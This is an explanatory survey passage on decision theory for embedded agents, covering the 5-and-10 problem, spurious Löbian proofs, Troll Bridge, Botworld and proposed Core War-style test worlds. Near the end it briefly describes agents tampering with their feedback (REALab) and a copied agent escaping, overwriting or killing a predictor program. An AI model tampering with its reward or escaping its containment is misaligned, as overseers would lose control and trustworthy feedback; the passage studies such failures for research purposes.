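The agent above looks only for proofs that the five is better. It can also prove the correct comparison, in which the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10, but it ignores that proof because *x* is not greater than *y*. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects to step 2 on this basis. If the agent acts on whichever comparison it proves first, the existence of a proof of P isn't enough to make it take the five. The agent would also have to prove that it won't find a contrary proof first, and the post argues that it can't. If the agent instead searches only for P, step 2 is correct, but the result is not very interesting because the programmer has built an agent that was always going to take the five.

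Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" in this way. An agent that accepts proofs in either direction may take the five or the ten, depending on the order of its search. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten in this simple world. Demski and Garrabrant reply that spurious proofs can also be short, and that making the world harder to predict lengthens the legitimate proofs but hardly lengthens the spurious ones.

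The lopsided agent is also less contrived than it looks. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, considers three kinds of agent. A *satisficer* takes any action that it can prove is good enough, for example one that pays at least 7. It is safe from spurious proofs because it only needs a proof about the action it takes. A *maximiser* is vulnerable to them because it compares all its actions, so it also needs proofs about actions it won't take. Maximising is unrealistic in practice, but a practical agent might well be a *meliorizer*, which has a fallback action and departs from it only if it finds a proof that another action is better. With the ten as its fallback, a meliorizer fails in the same way as the lopsided agent.

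*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) answers the objection more directly, because the agent in its model applies the same procedure to every action. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which researchers in this area try to turn into programs that search for proofs.) For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove it would get by taking that action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The agent has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that tells it whether a given statement has a proof, so its choice doesn't depend on which proofs are short.

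Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the payoff that it checks first for each action. For the 5-and-10 problem, with possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10 and ties going to the ten, his theorem gives these results:

| First payoff checked for the five | Checks 0 first for the ten | Checks 5 first for the ten | Checks 10 first for the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
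| 0 | Takes $10 | Takes $10 | Takes $10 |
| 5 | Takes $5 | Takes $10 | Takes $10 |
| 10 | Takes $5 | Takes $10 | Takes $10 |

Suppose the agent checks possible payoffs in order, starting with 0 for the ten and 5 for the five. If it could prove that it won't take the ten, it could prove any claim about what the ten pays. It would then keep the first payoff on its list, 0, and take the five. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it won't take the ten. If it instead starts with 0 for both notes, a similar Löbian argument proves that it won't take the five, and this leads it to correctly take the ten.

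The objection is still partly right. Benson-Tilsen marks the steps where the agent must know that it would find a proof with one payoff before a proof with another. If those steps always worked, the agent could use the same reasoning to prove that it takes the ten, and the proof system would contradict itself. An agent must know a good deal about its own search to make this mistake, and an agent that reads its own source code may know enough.

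### Handing the agent a bad proof

Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, and others asked for a concrete example. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) gives one by separating the agent that acts on proofs from the program that finds them. The agent, A, receives a proof as input and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, A takes that action. Otherwise, A decides by any other method, however good. A second program, Q, supplies the proof. The payoff is 5 if A(Q()) is action 1 and 10 otherwise.

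Let X be the claim that the payoff is 5 if the agent, given Q's output, takes action 1, and at most 5 if it takes any other action. Q searches all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it. If X is provable, Q finds a proof, the agent checks it and takes action 1, and the payoff is 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take any other action. So if X is provable, X is true, and by Löb's theorem X is provable. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes the smaller payoff.

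The proof has to refer to the agent's input as "Q()" rather than quoting it, because the input is the proof itself, and a proof can't contain its own full text along with other statements.

This is the most direct way to turn the 5-and-10 problem into a runnable test. The agent accepts a valid proof in favour of any action, so it isn't rigged. The result doesn't depend on its fallback method or on how it would have searched for proofs. The agent only needs a proof checker, which is ordinary software. As a control, a designer can replace Q with a program that returns a proof that action 2 pays $10 and nothing pays more. The same agent then earns $10, which shows that the choice of proof causes the $5 loss. Searching all proofs in order of length would take far too long, but the argument only requires that Q would eventually find a proof of X if one existed. A designer should therefore be able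 to put the Löbian proof early in the search order.

Q is designed to search for a spurious proof, but Slepnev shows that an ordinary proof searcher might find one by accident. Suppose the world runs a long computation before it pays the 10. A proof that action 2 is better now has to work through that computation. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it shows that the agent never reaches that part of the program. An agent that tries to save time by starting with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first.

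### Checking the best payoff first

One repair is to have the agent choose the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Slepnev's 2010 agent collected every payoff it could prove within a limit on proof length and acted on the largest. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that goes down a list of outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks every action and takes the first one that provably leads there. In the 5-and-10 problem, it starts with a payoff of 10, proves that taking the ten leads to it, and takes the ten.

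This method works because a false condition implies good outcomes as well as bad ones. If the agent could prove that it won't take the five, it could also prove that taking the five yields 10. If it checks the five first, it would then take the five and contradict its own proof, which is impossible in a sound system (one that proves only true statements). If it checks the ten first, it may well prove that it won't take the five, but this does no harm because it has already found the best outcome.

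Benson-Tilsen shows that in his model no other search order is guaranteed to work. If the agent starts its search below the highest possible payoff for even one action, there is some world with the same actions and possible payoffs in which it fails to take the best action. In the table above, the bottom-right cell shows the result of checking 10 first for both notes. Several other cells also give the right answer, but only because the true payoffs happen to be 5 and 10.

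Soares and Fallenstein list several drawbacks of the method. The agent needs a halting oracle, because it has to know that no proof of a better outcome exists before it settles for a worse one. They accept this requirement because they want to define the best action rather than write a practical program. The method also fails if the agent can't prove what an action leads to, which may happen when the world is random or contains other agents searching for proofs about this one.

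The method can also misjudge other programs. In the paper's example, a program always picks the lowest of three payoffs, 3, 2 and 1. When used to find the best action available to that program, the method may recommend the action that pays 2. The program provably never takes that action, so the statement "if the program takes it, the payoff is 3" is vacuously true. A designer therefore can't rely on the method to work out the right answer for whichever agent is being tested.

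### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov suggested a rule that attacks spurious proofs at their source. If the agent ever proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built this rule into an agent:

1. If the proof system proves that A() is not *a*, for some action *a*, return *a*.
2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for each action, and give up if some action has none.
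3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

The system can prove from the world's code alone that taking the ten pays 10. Suppose it could also prove that taking the ten pays 0. Since the world can't return both, the system could then prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. Step 1 would then make the agent take the ten, so the system would have proved something false. If the system is sound, it can't do this, so the agent can prove only the correct payoffs, and it takes the ten. Slepnev uses the same argument to show that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, and notes that the proof carries over to a symmetric prisoner's dilemma.

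If the system is sound, the agent never acts on step 1. Its presence still stops the system from proving in advance what the agent will do. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule.

Slepnev's agent also needs a halting oracle, so a runnable version has to limit proof length instead. The limit for step 1 has to be higher than the limit for step 2, because the proof that the agent won't take the ten contains both of the conflicting payoff proofs and is longer than either.

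### Copies of the agent and random exploration

*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, another forum post, suggests that the agent reason about two altered copies of itself. One copy takes the five at this decision and the other takes the ten, but they are otherwise identical to the agent. The agent then picks the action whose copy provably does best. A commenter objects that this reintroduces a clean separation between the agent and the rest of the world. The separation does no harm in the 5-and-10 problem, but the problem is interesting because an embedded agent doesn't automatically have one.

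Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons to doubt that a little uncertainty solves the problem, even though no real agent can be sure that its hardware will work. First, an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still reason badly about that case. Second, uncertainty gives every action an expected payoff, but that payoff may not be sensible. In their example, an agent nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it would then be malfunctioning. If it goes left for this reason, it is making the same mistake as the agent that takes the five.

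The agent can instead take each action at random with some small probability. If it plays repeatedly, it learns that taking the ten yields 10, and the task becomes a bandit problem again. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those turns as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Random exploration can mislead an agent whose world responds to its policy. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may fail to predict a single random theft, so the applicant could profit from it, but an applicant with a policy of stealing would not get the job. In the Newcomb bandit, too, a rare deviation earns more reward than a policy of deviating regularly.

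A comment on Slepnev's 2011 post points out that random deviations work as intended only if all copies of the agent deviate together, which isn't very realistic in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Troll Bridge

The post *Troll Bridge* describes a problem that defeats several of these repairs, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for going through the stream instead. If it crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the purely logical version, the dumb reason is that the agent's proof system is inconsistent.

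The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, which keeps it safe in the 5-and-10 problem. At the bridge it reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing pays −10, and I cross anyway.
2. I would cross only if I had also proved a better payoff for crossing. My proof system would then have proved two incompatible payoffs for something I actually do, so it would be inconsistent.
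3. In that case, the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay −10.
4. So if it is provable that crossing pays −10, then crossing pays −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent therefore takes the stream. This is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe. *Troll Bridge* objects to the reasoning rather than the choice, because the agent ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

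Reasoning with probabilities avoids some of the obstacles that Löb's theorem creates. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses expected-utility maximisers to study whether agents keep their properties over time, a question on which the theorem had obstructed earlier work with proof-based agents. At the bridge, however, probabilities make the agent's mistake more obvious. The agent in this version takes any action to which it assigns probability zero, which is the probabilistic form of playing chicken, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for that reason. A similar Löbian argument makes the agent certain that crossing ends in an explosion, so it would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing raised it by 10.

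Exploration doesn't solve the problem either. Exploring also counts as a dumb reason to cross, so the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore. *Troll Bridge* reports, without giving the proof, that one exploring agent could cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then discover the Löbian argument and stop. This agent uses *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improves as it runs. An ordinary reinforcement learner avoids this failure. If it starts out expecting a high enough reward from crossing, it keeps crossing. If it starts out doubtful, it crosses only when exploring, gets blown up every time, and learns to stay away.

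A commenter argues that the agent's reasoning is sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved its own reasoning consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it had better not cross. The post's author replies that a chess player who rejects a move because only a madman would play it hasn't looked at what the move does, and may think it mad only because she never plays it. The author grants that the principle behind this example would not get the agent across the bridge, and says it shows only that the explosion isn't a legitimate prediction.

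Designers of such agents need something like the chicken rule to block ordinary spurious proofs, but the rule also allows the proof at the bridge. *Troll Bridge* considers spurious proofs much the more common danger, so dropping the rule without a replacement would do more harm than good. The bridge problem may just be too hard, and designers may have to accept failure there.

### What the world and the agent each have to contain

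The world for the 5-and-10 problem is easy to write as a deterministic program that calls the agent and pays it according to the action it returns. The agent receives the program's source code. Benson-Tilsen calls such a world *behavioral* because any two agents that return the same action get the same payoff.

Troll Bridge is not behavioral, because the troll in the probabilistic version has to know which line of the agent's code led the agent to cross. A Newcomblike decision process receives only the probabilities of the agent's actions, so it lacks this information. Simulating the agent on other histories doesn't provide it either, since two programs can take the same actions on every history for different reasons. The environment therefore has to read the agent's code or a record of how the agent decided.

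The agent needs much more machinery than in the other dilemmas: a way to refer to its own source code, a proof system that covers both programs, and a rule that turns proofs into actions. A Q-learner in the same world faces only a bandit problem, and the one-line program "return 10" gets the maximum score. Slepnev and lemonhope both rule out such a program by asking for one agent that does well in many worlds. Slepnev's agents can read their options and payoffs in the world's source code, whereas an agent in lemonhope's simulated memory would first have to discover them.

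Nothing in the 5-and-10 world is random, so a single run gives the agent's exact score. But a good score can come from bad reasoning. Slepnev points out that if the branch with the long computation gives 0 instead of 10, a spurious proof may lead the agent to the correct action. A designer can run the agent in both versions to check for this. An agent that relies on the short spurious proof takes action 1 and scores 5 in both, while one that works out the payoffs correctly scores 10 in the original version and 5 in the modified one.

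## Worlds in which the agent's program is part of the world

In the 5-and-10 world, the agent can read its own source code, but it affects the world only through the action it returns, and nothing in the world can change its program. Some designers want to remove this protection and store the program in the same memory as the boxes and the money.

Demski and Garrabrant compare an agent in the usual arrangement to a person playing a video game, who sees the game only on the screen and acts on it only through the controller. An embedded agent has no fixed channels like these. It is also smaller than its world, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

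Worlds that contain the agent's program suit the dilemmas because a predictor needs no special access. In a Newcomblike decision process or an extended environment, the programmer gives the environment the agent's policy or code as an extra input. If the code is already part of the world, any other program there can read it, run it and act on the result.

### Botworld

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) built such a world, Botworld. MIRI released it in April 2014 as a technical report that is also a working Haskell program. Robots on a grid can move, lift and drop items, inspect or destroy other robots, and build new ones. Each time step has an environment phase, in which the robots' commands take effect, and a computation phase, in which each robot's computer runs.

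That computer is a row of memory registers. One holds the program, one receives a description of what has just happened in the robot's square, and one holds the robot's next command. A Botworld robot therefore has an input and an output. But a robot can overwrite its own program register, and a robot that inspects another can read all of the other's registers, including its program. A robot's program can therefore affect what happens to the robot even if the robot never issues a command.

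*Exploring Botworld*, a post by Soares, adds four games, including a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma has two squares, left and right, and each is one player's home. Each player's robot starts at home, carrying an item worth $1 to its own player and $2 to the other. The game lasts one time step, in which each robot either moves to the other square or stays. At the end, each player scores the items held by robots in their home square, no matter who owns the robots.

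| | Right robot moves | Right robot stays |
|---|---|---|
| Left robot moves | $2 each | Left player $0, right player $3 |
| Left robot stays | Left player $3, right player $0 | $1 each |

A robot cooperates by moving. A robot that stays keeps $1 at home for its player, and a visit from the other robot adds $2. Each payoff is 1 higher than in the twin game. Each robot has only one command, and inspecting the other robot would use it up, so neither can read the other's program before choosing.

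Loading the same program into both robots doesn't automatically produce a twin dilemma. If the program is simply "move right", the left robot cooperates, but the right robot can't move and stays at home with $3. A program that cooperates in both positions has to detect which square it is in, so it could also act differently in the two positions.

The stag hunt has two player robots, two hares and a stag. Each player's robot has just enough time to attack one animal, take an item and get home. A hare carries one item of low value. The stag carries two valuable items, but it has a shield, so it drops them only after two attacks. The timing means that both players have to attack it at once. Neither player can bring home both items.

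If a hare's item is worth *h* and each of the stag's is worth *s*, a player who goes for the stag gets *s* if the other player does too and nothing otherwise. A player who goes for a hare gets *h* either way. The stag is therefore the better target if the other player goes for it with probability above *h*/*s*. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent may cooperate here if it thinks the other player is likely enough to do the same. A designer who sees the agent chase a hare can't tell whether it reasoned badly or expected the other player to chase one.

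### A predictor that reads the program

Soares describes the precommitment game in a follow-up post, *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*. A robot named Rob starts at home with cargo worth $1. In the next square is Omega, whose cargo is worth $100 and whose shields make robbery impossible. Omega will trade, but only with a robot that has visibly committed itself to the trade. The game has five steps:

1. Rob moves into Omega's square.
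2. Omega inspects Rob's first eight registers.
3. If they pass, both robots drop their cargo.
4. Each picks up what the other dropped.
5. Rob carries the $100 cargo home.

Omega checks that those eight registers contain a "drop" command, a short program that issues it, and waiting loops that keep Rob from doing anything else in the meantime. It does this instead of simulating Rob, whose program may be enormous. To avoid trusting a dishonest robot, Omega refuses to trade with any robot whose registers don't have the required form, even one that was going to drop its cargo anyway.

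In Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends on what the agent would do. In the precommitment game, two robots that would issue exactly the same commands can get different payoffs, with one getting $100 and the other nothing, because only one has its registers in order. Troll Bridge can also give different payoffs to agents that would act identically, so an environment that receives only the agent's policy can't represent either problem.

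Soares uses the game to criticise AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the best expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so Soares imagines Rob running AIXItl, a version with limits on time and program length. AIXItl chooses only what goes into the output register. Its program stays the same at every step, so it never meets Omega's condition, even if the game repeats forever and Rob keeps its memory between rounds. The game includes a short hard-coded program that wins.

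A commenter on the post objects that this program wins because its author knew the rules. A learner that could rewrite itself would probably turn itself into something useless before it learned how its world worked. Another commenter proposes having AIXItl design a complete program for the robot, running that program, and then restoring AIXItl from a backup. This would let the robot rewrite its own code while keeping AIXItl in charge. But AIXItl would not understand that it could die, and something else in the world might interfere with the backup. Soares grants that some variant could probably be made to work, but he thinks it makes more sense to study self-modification with a model designed for it.

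AIXItl is far too slow to run, so the evidence for the failure is an argument rather than an experiment. More than a decade later, Wyeth (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that he could find no solid formal proof of the general claim that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent. He and Hutter investigated the claim and found both positive and negative results.

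Soares admits that Omega's demands are artificial, so he also describes HeatingUp, a game in which Omega never looks at the code. Omega and Rob get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if Omega defects. If Omega cooperates, Rob can get 3 by exploiting it, but working out how takes a long computation, which warms Rob's hardware. Omega defects if it detects the heat. Rob should therefore cooperate without thinking too hard, and an agent like AIXItl, which runs through a vast number of programs before every action, ends up with 1. An environment that encodes this game has to register how much the agent computes as well as what it does.

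Readers of *Exploring Botworld* asked whether competitions in Botworld between bots that follow different decision theories could show which theory earns more. One reply was that anyone able to program what each theory recommends in a given game could probably work out the result on paper. Soares presents Botworld as a way to illustrate how complex agents behave in simple games, not as an arena for competitions.

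### Agents in a circular memory

lemonhope wanted something simpler than Botworld that could serve as an arena. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* takes most of its design from Core War, a game from 1984 in which two players each write a short program in low-level machine instructions. Both programs run in the same memory until one takes control of the other. lemonhope also considered Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. It can run any program, but writing a dilemma in it by hand would take far too long.

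The world in lemonhope's design is a ring of memory slots. Each slot holds a value and two flags, which show whether the slot is money and whether an agent is currently executing there. An agent is little more than an *instruction pointer*, which marks the instruction it will carry out next. Each instruction fills three slots, one for the operation and two for the locations it works on. After an instruction is carried out, the pointer moves three slots ahead unless the instruction was a jump.

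Instructions give locations as distances, such as "five slots ahead". An agent therefore can't determine its absolute position on the ring, and a program that refers only to its own slots still works if copied elsewhere.

The agent learns about the world through conditional jumps, since it isn't given observations. These jumps send it to another part of its program if a condition holds and otherwise let it continue. One tests whether a given slot is money, and another tests whether an agent is executing there. Even to choose between $5 and $10, an agent would need a small program that tests the slots one by one, counts the money in each pile, and jumps according to which count is higher.

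Because lemonhope represents money as a flag, $1,000,000 may need a million slots. The slot's value could instead give the amount, but lemonhope doesn't specify whether it does. Smaller prizes, such as the $10 and $1 in Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, avoid this difficulty.

For the twin prisoner's dilemma, Omega copies one agent into two places. A ring suits this because the designer can make its two halves identical, so neither copy can tell from its surroundings where it is. But lemonhope has agents act one after another within each time step, so if each copy checks whether the other has moved, the second may get a different answer from the first. Botworld avoids this by separating computation from action.

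### Building Omega out of ordinary instructions

lemonhope's sketch of transparent Newcomb begins with $1,000,000 in one walled box and nothing in another. Omega is a program in the same memory, and it does the following:

1. It searches the memory until it finds the agent.
2. It copies the agent's program to a place nearby and builds walls around the copy.
3. It adds instructions to the end of the copy that return control to Omega.
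4. It runs the copy.
5. If the copy one-boxed, it destroys the walls around the million.
6. It starts the real agent.

lemonhope ends the last step with a question mark. The proposed instructions include none for pausing or starting another agent, and none for building a wall.

The sketch also leaves the other box empty, so the real agent gives up nothing by taking only the million once Omega has opened that box. To restore the dilemma, the designer has to add a smaller sum that the agent can always reach, and Omega should open the box with the million only if the copy leaves the smaller sum alone *when it sees that the million is available*.

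The copy therefore needs a full box. Nobody in this world can create money, and Omega can't fake it because the agent can test whether a slot is money, so the designer would have to place a second million inside the walls. The copy's other surroundings also have to match the agent's. An agent must start by searching the memory to learn anything, and it would find different things from inside Omega's walls than from its real position, so Omega would be testing how the agent behaves inside the walls.

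Running the copy is dangerous for Omega. In the sketch, Omega sends its own instruction pointer into the copied program and relies on the added instructions to get it back. Omega won't get the pointer back if the copy loops forever or jumps to some distant slot. lemonhope's design also includes an instruction that kills whichever agent executes it, so an agent could kill Omega by putting that instruction in its program. The copy might also overwrite Omega or move the money. lemonhope raises the problems of endless loops, escape and stolen money, but writes, "I have no idea about this part."

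A more cautious Omega would keep its pointer in its own code and simulate the copy. It could read the copy one instruction at a time, check that the instruction affects only slots inside the walls, carry out the effect itself, and stop after a fixed number of instructions. This is slower, because each simulated instruction takes several real ones, but it prevents both endless loops and escapes. The designer must then decide what Omega does if an agent hasn't answered in time. If Omega leaves the million walled in, it denies the money to some agents that would have one-boxed given more time, much as the Omega in Botworld rejects honest robots with untidy registers.

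### Why Omega can't predict everything

lemonhope observes that nothing in a world can perfectly simulate a part of the world that includes itself, because the simulator is always too small. Suppose that Omega occupies 10,000 slots and tries to keep an exact record of a region that includes those slots. The record alone needs at least 10,000 slots in general, which leaves no room for the program that uses it. A record might be shorter if much of the region is empty or repetitive, but Omega can't count on that.

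Newcomb's problem requires less. Omega only has to predict the agent in one situation, and the environment file states the maximum size of an agent, so the designer knows how much space to set aside. The difficulty returns if the agent's choice depends on a detailed simulation of Omega, because Omega would then have to simulate an agent that is simulating Omega. The agent therefore has to be smaller than Omega and use a rougher model of it.

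Omega also needs protection from the agent, which might otherwise rewrite it or simply open the box. lemonhope suggests several remedies, and each has a cost:

| Remedy | What it achieves | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only zones | The agent can study Omega's program but not change it | Omega still needs writable space for the copy, and must be able to open the box |
| Ten turns for Omega to each turn for the agent | Omega can react before the agent does damage | A slow simulation may need more than ten |
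| A limit on how far an instruction reaches | Omega can surround itself with a wide band of slots and attack anything that enters | Omega itself can no longer search distant memory without moving |
| Omega outside the world | Nothing inside can harm it | The agent can't find Omega's program and learn the rules from it |
| A rule that tampering is against the spirit of the game | Needs no programming | Someone has to decide what counts as tampering |

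Moving Omega outside the world is by far the easiest option. It also makes the world close to an extended environment, where the predictor runs the agent from a position the agent can't reach. The only part of the embedded design that remains is the agent's own program, which still sits in memory.

The trade-off matters because lemonhope wants the agent to discover its situation for itself. In lemonhope's sketch, a successful agent searches the memory for other programs, notices that one of them copies and runs agents, works out that this program also controls the walls around some money, and infers that one-boxing leads to the larger reward. It then announces its choice by writing a 1 in the right slot. Nearly every step contains the word "somehow", and lemonhope calls the whole sketch "probably very flawed".

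The agent spends most of that effort working out what situation it is in. An agent that failed in lemonhope's world would most likely have failed to understand Omega's program, so its low score would not be evidence about its decision theory. lemonhope considers marking the slot for the answer with a standard sequence, 1-2-3-3-2-1, that many agents would recognise. That would help, but it would reintroduce an output channel, because agents would know the slot was for answers.

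### Where the agent ends, and who gets the money

In lemonhope's design, an environment file contains *insertion points*, where agents begin. lemonhope anticipates the objection that this avoids the most important problem, since working out where an agent begins and ends may be the hard part of embedded agency. lemonhope replies that the problem returns in full if something can pause the agent and copy its code before it runs, because the agent must then work out what has happened and what else might have happened before making its choice.

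A commenter similarly objected to the scoring, because counting an agent's dollars requires a fixed rule for what belongs to the agent, and the project was meant to do without one. In this design, money goes to whichever instruction pointer absorbs it. But agents in Core War win by getting their opponents to execute the wrong code. If agent 1 gets agent 2's pointer to run agent 1's program, the dollars the program collects count for agent 2.

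The commenter would rather have agents try to change the world in some particular way. lemonhope agreed that counting dollars felt "fishy", but worried that agents would find loopholes in a goal of that kind and the dilemma would get lost. One compromise was to let agents paint money in their own colour, with each piece paintable only once. The score would then depend on the state of the world, regardless of who did the painting. Botworld already scores in roughly this way. It counts what is in a player's home square, so scoring doesn't require identifying which robots are part of the player's agent.

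lemonhope also considered a money counter that sits in the world but changes only when the agent picks up money. This protects the score by exempting it from the ordinary rules. Kumar, Uesato, Ngo and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe a test platform that drops that protection on purpose, so that agents can corrupt the process that produces their feedback. Their aim is to detect tampering. In a test of Newcomb's problem, tampering would be a nuisance, because an agent could score well without ever engaging with Omega.

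A program inside a world can still have a boundary around it. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) studies worlds like the Game of Life, in which each cell depends only on its immediate neighbours. If the cells along the edge of an embedded program are exactly its inputs and outputs, the program is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary agent that has a memory and sees only part of its environment. In lemonhope's ring, the agent's edge doesn't separate it from the world in this way, because an instruction can reach into the middle of another program unless the designer limits its range. This lets a predictor copy the agent without the agent noticing.

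### What exists

Anyone with Haskell can install MIRI's *Botworld* and watch its example games. lemonhope's post describes the automaton as work still to be done, and no implementation seems to have followed. lemonhope predicts that if a finished version failed, it would most likely be because people found successful agents only by automated search and then couldn't understand them.

Two years later, Miles considered a virtual machine similar to Core War but left it for future work, partly because standard learning algorithms couldn't easily run in it. His own model is a compromise in which the environment can change an agent's sensors, set of actions and "brain", but the agent can't alter the basic mechanism of actions and rewards. He regards even Core War as only nearly embedded, because no program can alter the instruction pointers themselves.

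In this model, a predictor is a kind of sensor. Miles illustrates it with Parfit's hitchhiker, which is similar to transparent Newcomb. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him there. His sensor reads her brain and is right 98 percent of the time. Being rescued is worth 1,000,000 to her and paying costs 20, so a hitchhiker who would pay averages about 979,980 and one who wouldn't averages 20,000. The sensor needs no walls or copies, and the hitchhiker can't tamper with it. Miles specified this environment but didn't code it.

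Sensors that read brains can still produce a circular definition. If two agents' sensors each report what the other shows, neither sensor has a defined value. Miles suggests limiting the computation available to sensors and brains. A cautious Omega would use the same kind of limit to deal with a copy that never stops.

The environments that Miles did code mostly test whether an agent can avoid harmful changes to itself. In one, stepping on a square of "whisky" permanently makes the agent choose at random 90 percent of the time. An ordinary Q-learner can't learn to avoid it. With Miles's algorithm, the agent sends a copy of itself onto the square, watches how much reward the copy gets, and follows only if the copy does better. This usually worked, although in one run the copy got lucky and the agent stepped on the square too. The agent does for itself roughly what Omega does in lemonhope's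 sketch, but Miles had to give it the ability to copy itself and a sensor that shows the copy's reward.

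## What counts as acting well, and what learning agents do

An environment can reward an agent correctly and still leave open whether the agent chose well. In the Newcomb bandit, an agent that always one-boxes gets 10 each round, though it could have taken both boxes in that round and got 15. An agent that always two-boxes gets only 5, but it could not have got more in any round, because the opaque box is always empty.

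By policy value, the one-boxer does twice as well. A designer could instead mark each action by whether it was the best available, given the policy the agent was following. The two-boxer then gets full marks and the one-boxer fails every round.

### Changing the action or changing the agent

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats the dispute over what counts as acting well as a disagreement about experimental design. In Newcomb's problem, one can vary either the act or the decision theory and measure the effect. Philosophers do this in thought experiments, but the designer of a test environment can run both experiments on a computer.

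The designer can vary the act by letting the environment fill the boxes and then replacing the agent's choice with a random one. Whatever the agent's policy, the average payoff is 5 higher in runs where it ends up with both boxes than in runs where it ends up with one. The designer can vary the theory by swapping in a different agent before the environment makes its prediction. The agent that one-boxes then gets 10, and the agent that two-boxes gets 5. Both results are correct, but the first measures the effect of the act once the boxes are filled, while the second also includes the effect of the agent's theory on the prediction.

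Greene borrows a version of the story from the philosopher James Joyce that makes the case for two-boxing vivid. On Monday a psychologist stops a man on his way to the bank and offers him $1,000. The Friday before, the psychologist deposited $1,000,000 in the man's account if he predicted that the man would refuse. Refusing clearly doesn't change how much is in the account, but people whose decision theory recommends refusing tend to find a million dollars there.

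Greene prefers to vary the theory. He finds it odd that being rational should make an agent do worse than others with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. Whether we vary the act or the theory also matters in Death in Damascus. Varying the theory gives a stable answer, but varying the act does not, because the better city changes with what the agent expects to do. If Death's predictions are nearly perfect, almost everyone dies whatever theory they follow, so the best theory is the one that sends them to the more pleasant city. Agents who follow that theory also buy the truly random coin that a CDT agent declines.

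The result of an experiment on theories can depend on where the experiment starts. Greene starts when the agent can adopt a theory. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, nothing the agent adopts can affect the forecast, and the experiment tests whatever produced the agent. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about a predictor that reads the agent's DNA at birth. A CDT agent asked at any later time which policy to commit to still picks two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues define the best policy evidentially, which removes the problem for their purposes. In a test of learning programs, the equivalent would be a predictor that reads only the program's initial settings. The program's winnings would then depend heavily on those settings, and nothing it learned could affect whether the box was filled.

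Scoring only some of the runs can also reverse a ranking. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose computer program will publish a damaging secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim pays $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she wrongly predicts this of 0.09 percent of those who would refuse. A victim who always pays loses $1,000 every time, while one who always refuses is blackmailed in 0.09 percent of runs and loses $900 on average, so refusing is the better policy. But a designer who scores only the runs in which the program started will see payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000.

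### Does the environment reward irrationality?

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Joyce answers that the predictor rewards irrationality. On this view, one-boxing is like giving up smoking in the smoking lesion problem, a sacrifice that can't bring about what the agent wants, and an agent isn't at fault for being in a situation where rational people are penalized.

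Yudkowsky and Soares grant that someone can always design a dilemma to reward a bad theory. For example, an agent that picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet does badly in nearly every dilemma, but gets rich if a predictor pays only agents that follow this rule and punishes everyone else. They argue that Newcomb's problem is different because the payout depends only on which action the predictor expects, however the agent reaches its decision. An EDT agent, an FDT agent and a one-line program that returns "one box" all get the million.

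They also point out that a CDT agent itself treats one-boxing and giving up smoking differently if it can commit to one-boxing before the prediction and to not smoking before the cancer spreads. It would commit to one-boxing, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box, but it wouldn't commit to not smoking, because refraining has no effect on the cancer.

Greene reads some causal theorists, including David Lewis, as making the more modest claim that the predictor rewards one-boxing even though one-boxing is irrational. That position is consistent. Greene thinks its defenders should accept that rational agents end up poorer here, and stop blaming the predictor. A designer who shares their position can still count an agent's dollars, but shouldn't treat the total as a measure of rationality.

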